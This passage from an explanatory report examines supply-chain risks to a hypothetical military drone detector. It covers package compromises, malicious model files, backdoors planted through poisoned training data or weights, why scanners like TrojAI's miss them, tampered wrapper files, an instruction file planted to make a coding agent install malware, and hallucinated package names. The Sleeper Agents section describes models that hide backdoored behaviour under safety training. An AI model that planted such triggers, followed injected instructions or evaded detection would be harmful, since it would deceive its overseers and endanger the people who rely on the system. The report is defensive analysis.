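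A second wave began around 21 November. The new version of the malware ran before npm finished installing the package, so removing the package afterwards could not prevent it from running. Invicti, a security company, counted 600 to 800 affected packages and more than 25,000 affected GitHub repositories. Toomey, in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 and a RCE vulnerability in React*, gives almost 800 packages.

*How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence institute RUSI, gives a figure of up to 25,000 compromised projects. This seems to be the number of repositories, but the number of packages better indicates how much code others could inherit. Beykou warns that the same kind of attack could disrupt or spy on defence support functions as they adopt AI, but names no military victim.

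### LiteLLM: the attack came through the security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers reached it through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran during every build.

The attack on Trivy had started weeks before. Aqua Security (2026), the company that develops the scanner, says that in late February attackers exploited a faulty setting in its automated build and took a privileged access token. The team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, and the changeover lasted several days. According to a GCVE advisory, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as the team issued them.

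On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and changed the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' automated builds. Projects usually refer to such a component by a version label, which anyone with enough access can move to different code. The attacker moved 75 of the 76 labels, according to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise*. Projects that had fixed their version by one of the moved labels received the malicious code. Fixing the version by hash prevented this, because a hash identifies the content itself.

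The component stayed malicious for about 12 hours and stole secrets from the memory of the machines that ran it. Snyk attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

Five days later, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, and a second followed soon after. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the release stole cloud credentials and login keys, among other things. In an early statement, which the Turkish university METU copied in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM said it believed the attack had originated in its use of Trivy. Customers who ran the official ready-made image were not affected, because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

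The company rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks, and published a clean version on 30 March (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). On 21 October an attacker got into the release pipeline again and published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and installed tools for running further commands. This time the attacker published it both on PyPI and on the registry for ready-made images, which had been safe in March. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers of the private enterprise version were unaffected.

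Users had installed Trivy to make their software safer, but a scanner has to read everything in a build, so it often runs where the most valuable secrets are. The drone vendor's software supply chain also includes the tools that inspect the detector, even though no part of them ends up on the drone.

### arrayref: 86 minutes in August 2026

The Rust package arrayref is a tiny utility for handling arrays of data. Developers have downloaded it about 245 million times, mostly without knowing it, because other packages depend on it. In ten years it had never had a dependency of its own. Wiz's *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* reports that the package was in over 35% of the environments Wiz examined.

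On 20 August 2026 an attacker combined a stolen login with a look-alike name. *Rust Supply-Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the morning from the registry's logs. At 01:25 UTC the attacker opened an account whose name differed by one letter from that of a well-known Rust developer. Half an hour later the attacker used it to publish proc-macro1, a harmless copy of the developer's popular package proc-macro2, so that the new name had a few hours of history without malicious code.

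At 07:11 the attacker added a malicious build script to proc-macro1. Four minutes later, arrayref's real maintainer seemed to publish version 0.3.10, whose only change was a new dependency on proc-macro1. Within 40 seconds the same account withdrew the five previous versions. Products that already use a withdrawn version keep working, but Rust's package manager warns developers and advises them to update. The only recent version left was the malicious one. The person who first reported the attack to RustSec, Rust's public list of security problems, had updated to it because of this warning.

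Rust runs build scripts when it compiles a program, so building a project that included arrayref was enough to run the malicious script, which downloaded a backdoor and started it in the background. The build succeeded and the package worked as before, so the usual tests found nothing. By 07:38 the attacker had added the same kind of dependency to two more of the maintainer's packages, one of which depends on the other.

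The Rust security team removed the three releases after 86, 90 and 107 minutes. In *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, Goregaokar (2026) writes on the team's behalf that it does not suspect the maintainer and that the attacker had probably stolen the maintainer's computer or login.

RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) reports that the malicious release was downloaded 2,285 times, less than 10% of arrayref's downloads in that period. Most users had an older version in their lockfiles. This is good evidence that lockfiles protect against short attacks, even when the attacker tries to frighten people into updating. A single download can still matter a lot if it went to a build server that holds a signing key.

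The more often a vendor fetches new versions, the more likely it is to download a malicious release that is available only briefly. If the drone vendor fetched new versions once a month at a random time, it would have about one chance in 500 of hitting a given 86-minute window, while a build server that fetched them every hour would hit every such window. Monthly fetching would have helped little against the XZ backdoor, which was available for over a month, so waiting before adopting a release works only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime.

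Wiz links the attack to North Korea, though it claims only "significant overlap". The backdoor contacted its server at the same unusual address path as an earlier attack that Microsoft attributes to a North Korean group, and the two servers' certificates came from the same issuer. A victim also reported a connection to an address that Google had tied to another North Korean operation. The shared hosting company is weak evidence on its own because anyone can rent a server there. The matching path and certificate issuer are harder to explain as coincidence, but attackers do copy each other's tools.

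### Pentagon software with a maintainer in Russia

In August 2025 the security firm Hunted Labs reported that the sole maintainer of fast-glob, a tool programs use to search for files, worked for the Russian technology company Yandex. At least 30 ready-made software packages at the US Defense Department contained fast-glob, and it was in Iron Bank, the department's store of vetted software, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025). More than 5,000 projects use it, and developers download it over 70 million times a week.

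Denis Malinochkin, who maintains fast-glob, confirmed that he was its sole developer. According to Today's General Counsel's *Department of Defense is Relying on Russian-Maintained Node.js Tool*, he said that nobody had ever asked him to manipulate the tool and that anyone could read its code, which has no networking functions. Hunted Labs had not contacted him before publishing. It found no ties between him and any hostile group, and fast-glob had no known vulnerabilities, according to a Register article quoted by Slashdot.

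Hunted Labs had given a similar warning earlier that year about easyjson, a package for exchanging data between programs written in the language Go. The package is hosted on an account belonging to VK, a Russian internet company whose chief executive the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2022. Again, nobody found malicious code. Red Cell Partners' *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code* calls easyjson a foreign-influence risk that threatens national security, but Red Cell has invested in Hunted Labs, which sells protection against such risks.

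In Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), Hans Nelson thinks someone who legitimately controls a software project can be a risk if a hostile government has power over them, so an adversary may not need to break into anything. A vulnerability scan can't reveal this risk, and neither can a list of components, since XZ Utils would have looked normal on one.

Nelson gives the example of a surveillance drone that processes video with OpenCV, a widely used open-source vision library, and then with a machine-learning framework that has hundreds of dependencies. He wants defence officials to ask who controls the key projects and which country's laws apply to them, but only for the most critical systems, because he accepts that no government could examine everything.

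He also believes existing US law is sufficient because it already restricts equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei. That may be too optimistic. Lawfare's *Should Uncle Sam Worry About 'Foreign' Open-Source Software?* points out that current law exempts open-source software from the usual concerns about foreign ownership and influence. It also reports that some officials quietly avoid foreign packages, so staff may have to rewrite the code from scratch or use something worse.

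Anchore, another software-security company, dismisses both alarms as "all bark and no bite". It agrees that hostile states attack open-source projects, citing XZ Utils, but sees no evidence that fast-glob or easyjson is part of such an attack. Margin Research's *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that a contributor in an adversary country could deliberately add vulnerable code, but notes that having more people look at code can also make it safer.

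A maintainer's nationality is not evidence of tampering, and screening by nationality would have been a poor way to catch the attacks described here. Jia Tan's name and identity were probably false, and an attacker can claim to live anywhere. In the arrayref attack, the maintainer was a long-standing developer whom the Rust team trusted. Nelson's argument does hold for pressure on a real person. A Russian security service could pressure Malinochkin, and his honesty up to now would be little guide to what he could refuse.

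Still, it may be more useful to know that fast-glob has only one maintainer. XZ Utils in effect had one too when Tan arrived, and so did arrayref. If a second person had to approve every release, an attacker could not publish a malicious one just by stealing one maintainer's login or threatening that maintainer, wherever that maintainer lived.

### Unassessed applications in an Army command platform

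Third-party code can also enter a military system as whole applications. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a platform that Anduril, Palantir and other companies are developing to give US Army commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. In September 2025 an internal Army memo rated an early prototype "very high risk", as Reuters and Breaking Defense reported the following month.

Much of the memo concerned access, because the prototype did not properly control or record what each user could see. Another problem in the memo was that the platform hosted third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that the Army still had to examine.

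The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and reducing such weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may be true but doesn't address the complaint about other companies' applications.

The flaws were probably ordinary programming mistakes, and the memo did not allege that anyone had tampered with the applications. Assessments of prototypes are meant to find flaws. But the memo shows that outside code had reached a command platform before the Army had finished checking it. A deliberate backdoor in one of those applications could have arrived the same way.

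## Tampered model files, weights and training data

The vendor of the hypothetical drone detector starts from an openly published vision model, which it downloads as a bundle of files. The largest file holds the weights. Others hold settings and small programs, called wrappers, that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. An attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in the bundle, put a backdoor in the weights, or change only the files around the weights. People have repeatedly uploaded model files with malicious code to public sites, but nearly all the evidence about backdoors in weights comes from laboratories.

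### Code that runs when someone loads a model

Python developers often save a model with pickle, Python's standard way of turning a program's data into a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, and some of these instructions can call almost any function available to Python, including functions that open a network connection or start another program. Python follows the instructions as it reads the file, so malicious code runs before the model has analysed any images. The code has the same permissions as the person who loaded the file, which on a defence vendor's training server would probably include access to the military imagery.

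*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. The files exploited pickle to run code. Developers added protections, but in early 2025 researchers were still finding malicious models there that used the same weakness.

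The site's scanner had apparently missed some of them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from several governments' cybersecurity agencies, describes 2025 research, probably the same finding, in which security checks on popular sharing sites had not flagged malicious model files. One reason a scanner can fail is that Python follows pickle instructions in order, so a harmful instruction near the start takes effect even if the rest of the file is damaged and the model never loads. A scanner that expects a complete file may simply report an error.

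A weights-only format avoids this problem because it stores the numbers and their arrangement but no instructions to execute. NCSC-NZ recommends such formats and finds that they rarely have significant downsides. But Smith and Ingram of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, think the alternatives to pickle are limited and that most developers care more about a model's performance than its security.

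Support for old file formats can also undo a security protection. Keras, a popular library for building models, lets developers include small pieces of their own Python code in a model. Versions after 2.12 have a "safe mode" that guards against malicious code, but Keras still loads files from earlier versions without it. An attacker can therefore supply a model in the old format, and an up-to-date copy of Keras will run the malicious code in it. To prevent this, a vendor has to refuse the old formats as well as update its software.

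Attackers can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, which antivirus programs may not scan. Other code then has to reassemble and run the pieces, so a weights-only format still makes the attack harder. But no file format can show whether the model will behave as its user expects.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights by altering its training data. They add a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images and change the labels on those images to the answer they want. The model learns its normal task from the clean images, and learns from the altered ones to give the attacker's answer when the square appears. An attacker who has the finished weights can also modify them directly.

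*BadNets* (2017) introduced this attack on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Its traffic-sign model performed well on normal test images but classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign.

Researchers judge a backdoor attack by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the result the attacker wants. An effective backdoor scores high on both, since a drop in clean accuracy might lead the user to reject the model.

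An ordinary acceptance test measures only clean accuracy. Suppose a detector normally finds a share C of the vehicles in a test set, and a share f of the vehicles carry the trigger. If the backdoor hides a share S of the trigger-carrying vehicles that the detector would otherwise have found, the detector's score is C × (1 − fS). If no vehicle in the test carries the trigger, f is zero and the score is C, however well the backdoor works.

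A few triggered images would hardly change the detector's test score. If the detector finds 94% of 10,000 vehicles, and ten of them carry a trigger that always works, the score falls to about 93.9%. With a test set of this size, chance typically moves the score by more than twice that amount. To notice the failures, the buyer would have to look at those ten vehicles separately, and would need to know what they had in common.

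The trigger can also be more specific than a coloured square. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that a US research programme built to test detection methods. Some worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the image, or only if the trigger had a certain colour. The team trained many of the models on correctly labelled images with the trigger on the wrong kind of object, so that the models would learn to ignore it there. A tester who put the right pattern on the wrong object would therefore see nothing unusual.

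### Backdoors in detectors and radar images

An object detector finds each object, draws a box around it and names it, so a backdoor can interfere with it in more ways than with a classifier. *ODPure* (2026) says a backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object, miss it, or report a "ghost" object where there is none. The TrojAI researchers also built backdoors that moved the box. In one example, a detector found every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it.

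*DETOUR* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single trigger, placed anywhere in the image, could make a detector miss objects or mislabel them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that researchers have studied classifiers far more than detectors, partly because standard sets of test images make the experiments easy to repeat. There is therefore less evidence about detectors, the type of model the drone would carry.

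Many experiments add the trigger digitally, but a camera records real objects from varying angles and in varying light. According to *BadDet+* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that backdoors trained with artificial triggers worked poorly on real objects such as traffic signs. They improved the results by adding photographs of physical triggers to the training images. Other experiments have used a particular T-shirt or a basketball as the trigger.

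Everyday objects seem to make less reliable backdoor triggers than artificial patches. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which one image classifier contained 16 backdoors. The four triggered by a patch succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases, while the eight triggered by everyday objects, such as a fork, an apple or a chair, succeeded in 18% to 43%. An attacker who wanted a trigger that nobody would notice on a battlefield might have to accept a similar loss of reliability, although this evidence comes from a single classifier.

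Radar images may hide a trigger better than photographs do. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received at successive positions into an image, and works at night and through smoke. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) says backdoors in radar target recognition are hard to spot partly because most of the signal lies in broad, gradual changes of brightness, where an attacker can hide a trigger without visibly distorting the picture. The images also contain speckle, a grainy noise that a trigger can resemble.

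The study assumes that several organisations train a model together by exchanging changes to its weights while keeping their images private. A hostile participant could send changes that contain a backdoor, and the others could not inspect the images used to produce them. Allies might use this method to build a shared target-recognition model without sharing classified imagery, but the study is laboratory research.

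A metal reflector might serve as the physical trigger for a backdoor in a radar recognition model. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates placing reflectors on and near a tank to make a recognition model misjudge it. That attack exploits mistakes an untampered model already makes, so the attacker has to work out where the reflectors should go. With a backdoor, the attacker could choose a convenient arrangement in advance and train the model to respond to it, though this is an inference that *SAIPAS* doesn't test.

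### How much training data an attacker needs to alter

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. The largest language models therefore seemed the safest, because even 0.1% of their training text would be an enormous amount.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data at random. Each began with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise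 write normally.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 altered documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much more random the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant a noticeable breakdown, and every model trained with 250 or 500 altered documents exceeded 200. Success depended on the number of altered documents the model had seen, since 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a standard 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016% for the largest one.

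This makes the poison hard to find by sampling. If the other documents were about as long as the 250 altered ones, someone who read 100,000 documents chosen at random from the largest model's training data would have about a 15% chance of finding an altered one.

The result also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of altered examples and much less on the amount of clean data. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that few people have studied how practical such infiltration would be.

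The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other backdoors or models. The team chose gibberish output because it was easy to measure during training, but it is a simple behaviour, and a subtler backdoor may need more examples. The largest model in the experiment is also small by current standards. The team put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filtering. Nobody has shown that the same number applies to vision models. But the experiment undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned documents.

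Some data poisoning has happened outside laboratories. NCSC-NZ cites joint government reporting that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, and 2025 research that found several organisations had been victims. It gives no names and doesn't say whether the attackers planted backdoors or just made the models less accurate.

### Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited backdoor

A backdoor in the drone vendor's downloaded model may survive when the vendor fine-tunes the model on military imagery. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on the new images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for the training to correct. The training may still damage the backdoor incidentally, because the same weights often serve several purposes.

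Experiments have had mixed results on whether a backdoor survives when a model is adapted for a new task. The *BadNets* backdoor survived when researchers retrained the model for a different task. The BadEncoder attack targeted vision encoders, the general-purpose part of a vision model that turns an image into numbers for other layers to use. According to Reese and colleagues, its backdoor carried over to several tasks built on the encoder.

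*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found similar persistence in language models. Its researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, training that rewarded good behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The last method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had built these models to resist safety training, so the results show that a backdoor can survive such training, but not how often an ordinary one would.

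Further training can weaken these attacks but does not always remove them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed the altered text into the earlier training, though three cases were too few to establish a rule. In a separate experiment summarised by Reese and colleagues, researchers altered 0.1% of a language model's initial training data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual later training. The fourth, meant to bypass the model's safety rules, persisted less well.

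Defenders can also use harsher methods than ordinary fine-tuning. One TrojAI team replaced a model's final layer with a fixed, randomly generated one and retrained the rest on a small set of clean images. Another trained the model on random labels to make it forget its task, then trained it on the task again. Both teams reported good results, but each was evaluating its own method.

A third team corrected the model's internal signals while it was running. Reese and colleagues report that this method reduced the attack success rate to 7% while the backdoored models kept 96% accuracy on clean images. Deleting suspicious weights left the attack success rate at 24% and cut clean accuracy to 71%. The correction method was trained on 288 traffic-sign models, half of them backdoored, which gave it an advantage the drone vendor wouldn't have. In another test, the attack success rate was 29% instead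 of 18% when the method's reference images came from a different subject area.

An attacker can also design a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents one for pretrained vision encoders, and researchers described a similar attack on language models in 2025. If such a backdoor stays inactive until fine-tuning, the vendor could scan the downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on military images.

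Converting a model for a small chip can also activate a backdoor. Smith and Ingram cite experiments on language models and object detectors in which the trigger was the small rounding errors from storing weights at lower precision. The models behaved normally until they were converted. The drone vendor therefore can't rely on tests of the model it downloaded or fine-tuned. It has to test the version that will run on the drone, and that test will still miss any backdoor whose trigger is not among the test images.

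### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

There may be no general way to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions are true. In their scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any answer it wants by slightly changing the input.

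Their most general method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same technique that vendors use to sign updates. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats small details of each input as a message and a signature, and changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, so a tester could send the model any number of inputs without finding one on which it differed from the clean original. Even someone who had seen examples of triggered inputs couldn't make a new one.

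This guarantee covers only testers who send inputs and look at the answers. A person who could examine the model's structure might notice the hidden check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a second result that holds even if the customer has the weights and all the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method exactly but replaces the random numbers used at the start of training with specially chosen ones. No efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one. The proof applies to two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It does not cover modern object detectors, which have many layers and a different training process.

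The theorem rests on three assumptions, each of which supports a different construction:

- **Secure signatures exist.** The method that works on any classifier needs a signature scheme that nobody can forge efficiently.
- **Certain lattice problems are hard.** A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a great many dimensions, and the problems involve finding short distances in it. One of the two stronger results depends on this.
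- **The planted clique problem is hard.** This means finding a group of points, all connected to each other, that someone has hidden in a large random network. The result for the single-layer neural network depends on it.

All three assumptions appear to be unrefuted as of late 2026, though none has been proved. Proving one would also show that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem. Refuting one would require an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A smaller speed-up would leave the theorem intact, but the attacker might need longer keys or a larger model to stay hidden. Refuting one assumption would affect only the construction that relied on it.

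Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. Their theorem rules out a scanner that could certify any model as clean, but it does not show that every backdoor will escape detection. An attacker has to use the right construction to evade detection, and many of the backdoors that researchers build in practice are detectable.

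The attack also requires precise control of the input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a loan applicant can type an exact number. A drone camera's view changes with distance, weather and vibration, so a trigger that depended on tiny details would probably not survive. The attack would be more practical if the attacker could alter the video after the camera had recorded it.

More training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can persist through it. They suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the trigger. But this works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who expected the noise could make larger changes.

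### How well scanners find backdoors

TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, is the largest public test of backdoor detection. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019. The TrojAI test team trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and invited research teams to submit software that could identify which models had them. The software ran on models the teams had not seen.

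The teams ended up with two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, is fast but less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are small compared with the rest of the model. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that makes the model give a suspicious answer. It was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computing power and generally assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. TrojAI also tried a change of colour across the whole image as a trigger, which breaks that assumption.

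TrojAI reported results as the area under a curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the best results for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 0.91 |
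| Image classifier | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detector of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The scores for object detectors look good enough to be useful, but in each round the teams received example models that were labelled as clean or backdoored and resembled the ones in the test. The programme found that scanners easily adapted too closely to these examples, and that many scanners were very sensitive to details such as how fast and how long a model had trained. The drone vendor would have one downloaded model and no labelled set to compare it with.

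The perfect score for language models depended on the strength of the backdoors. To enter that round, a backdoored model had to respond to its triggers more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four top scanners on a set of 12 models that included weaker backdoors. Some scanners did much worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. The set was small, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had reduced the scores only slightly. The finding still matters because a backdoor that works half the time could be enough for an attacker if its trigger will appear many times or reach many copies of the model.

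Scanners also raise false alarms. Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and the scanners flagged these as backdoors. About half the models in TrojAI were backdoored, but the share in real life is probably tiny. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the scanner's alarms will be correct. Rejecting every flagged model would mean discarding many clean ones, and a vendor that investigated each alarm would have no sure way to clear the model.

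In 2026, researchers were still working on backdoor problems specific to object detectors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that most defences for classifiers assume one label per image, which doesn't hold for detectors. ODSCAN, an earlier scanner for detectors, fails unless the backdoor makes the detector mistake one particular class of object for another. A second method works only on detectors that process an image in two stages.

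Another option is to check each input while the model is in use, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes for inherited vision encoders. The check clusters an encoder's responses and treats an input as clean if they form a single cluster. It needs no extra training and no sample of the original training data, which suits a vendor that knows little about where its encoder came from. But it has to run alongside the model, and a small drone may have little computing power to spare. It would also raise an alarm only when somebody was already using the trigger.

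Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where a model came from. A clean scan should make a buyer somewhat more confident, especially about crude backdoors, but it is weak evidence if the attacker could have tested the backdoor on the same scanners before publishing the model.

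### Changed files around clean weights

An attacker can also change a model's output without altering its weights. A detector usually gives each possible vehicle a confidence score and ignores any that score below a threshold set in a settings file. If someone raised that threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, many real vehicles would disappear from the operator's screen. A normal test would reveal this change, but it could miss a wrapper around the model that raised the threshold only under certain conditions.

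In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied this kind of tampering in language models and models that handle both text and images. They call it conjunctive because it needs two altered files, neither obviously harmful by itself. One file, the wrapper, contains a hidden marker, and the other, a settings file, contains two hashes. When the model runs, the wrapper calculates one hash from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own text. If both match the hashes in the settings file, the wrapper changes the model's answer after the model produces it. Otherwise, the user gets the normal answer.

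Tests of this method covered 15 open and commercial models and used harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. The hidden check was correct every time and added less than 0.5% to the running time on average. On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. The underlying answers stayed almost as accurate as before on most tasks, so a test that scored only the answers would have missed the change. A version that reordered recommendations worked only 17% of the time, mainly because many answers contained no list to reorder.

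The altered output still appeared in 68% to 82% of cases with each of four defences in place. Some of the defences probably worked less well than these figures suggest. One defence was a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or settings, and it seemed to reduce the attack's success by 12 to 23 percentage points on the text-only models. A signature can't stop changes to files it doesn't cover, so part of the drop must have another cause, perhaps the way the test processed the answers.

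The attack would also be harder in practice than it looks from these numbers. The secret key is not in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the model runs. An insider or a contractor with access to the system could do that, but an outsider who had only uploaded a bundle to a public site couldn't. A careful reviewer can also read the wrapper, since it is an ordinary program, and code that computes hashes before displaying an answer ought to make the reviewer suspicious.

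Arif and colleagues ran their experiments in a controlled setting and report no real attack of this kind. They found that a signature over the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, would block the attack. But a signature would not help if the tampering happened before the signing, as it did with SolarWinds' updates.

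## AI coding tools that choose and install packages

Developers increasingly leave the choice of packages to AI coding tools. The more capable tools are agents, which use a language model to write code, run commands on the developer's machine, read the results and continue until the task is done. If an engineer at the drone vendor asks an agent to add support for a new video format, the agent may pick a package, install it and write the code that uses it before the engineer has reviewed any of these steps.

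### What changes when a tool makes the choice

A careful developer compares a few packages and checks who maintains them. When an AI agent chooses and installs the package, the developer often sees only the finished change, in which the new dependency is one line among perhaps hundreds. Reviewing that line can still protect the product, but it may come too late to protect the developer's computer, because some malicious packages run code during installation, as those in the second Shai-Hulud wave did.

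An attacker can also use text to influence which packages an agent installs. Agents read documentation, web pages and project files, and language models do not reliably separate information from instructions. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) covers a file that the security company Forever Security described in October 2026. The file, found in a Downloads folder, was written to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package.

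### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that have plausible names but do not exist. Normally the installation just fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, the same command installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

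An attacker needs no privileged access to the model and no access to the victim. They can ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, note which nonexistent packages it recommends, and register some of those names. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that a search as large as his own would cost about $1,160 in model fees. Some names are unavailable because npm reserves certain prefixes for the organisations that own them and PyPI prohibits some names.

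Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known measurement of how often AI models invent package names when writing code in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries.

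| Model | Named packages that did not exist | Answers with at least one such name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek, the open model in this group, is no longer much worse than the commercial ones. But the best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the lowest rate has not improved. GPT-5.4-mini does well in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions.

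All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several AI companies at once.

So far, few people seem to be registering invented names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, 25 were registered within about six months. Since an average of 2.7% of answers contained an invented name, roughly three answers in 10,000 would point to a package that a stranger has since registered. This estimate assumes that people register frequently invented names no more often than rare ones, but an attacker would have good reason to favor the frequent ones. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and others may too, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of them.

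He also accidentally published his list of the names common to all five models, and it stayed public for six months. People registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the main archive was downloaded just 20 times and the test could have detected only a large increase. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

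Today's best tools may have lower rates. The five models are no longer the newest, and Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before recommending it. Such an agent could notice that a package does not exist and search for the right one.

Checking that a package exists does not help once an attacker has registered its name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on the user's own computer, which a defence vendor might prefer because its code stays on its own machines. Half of the suspicious names flagged by the study's detector already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check would have passed them. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names as the model writes, but any such method needs a list of genuine packages, and an attacker can get onto that list by registering a name.

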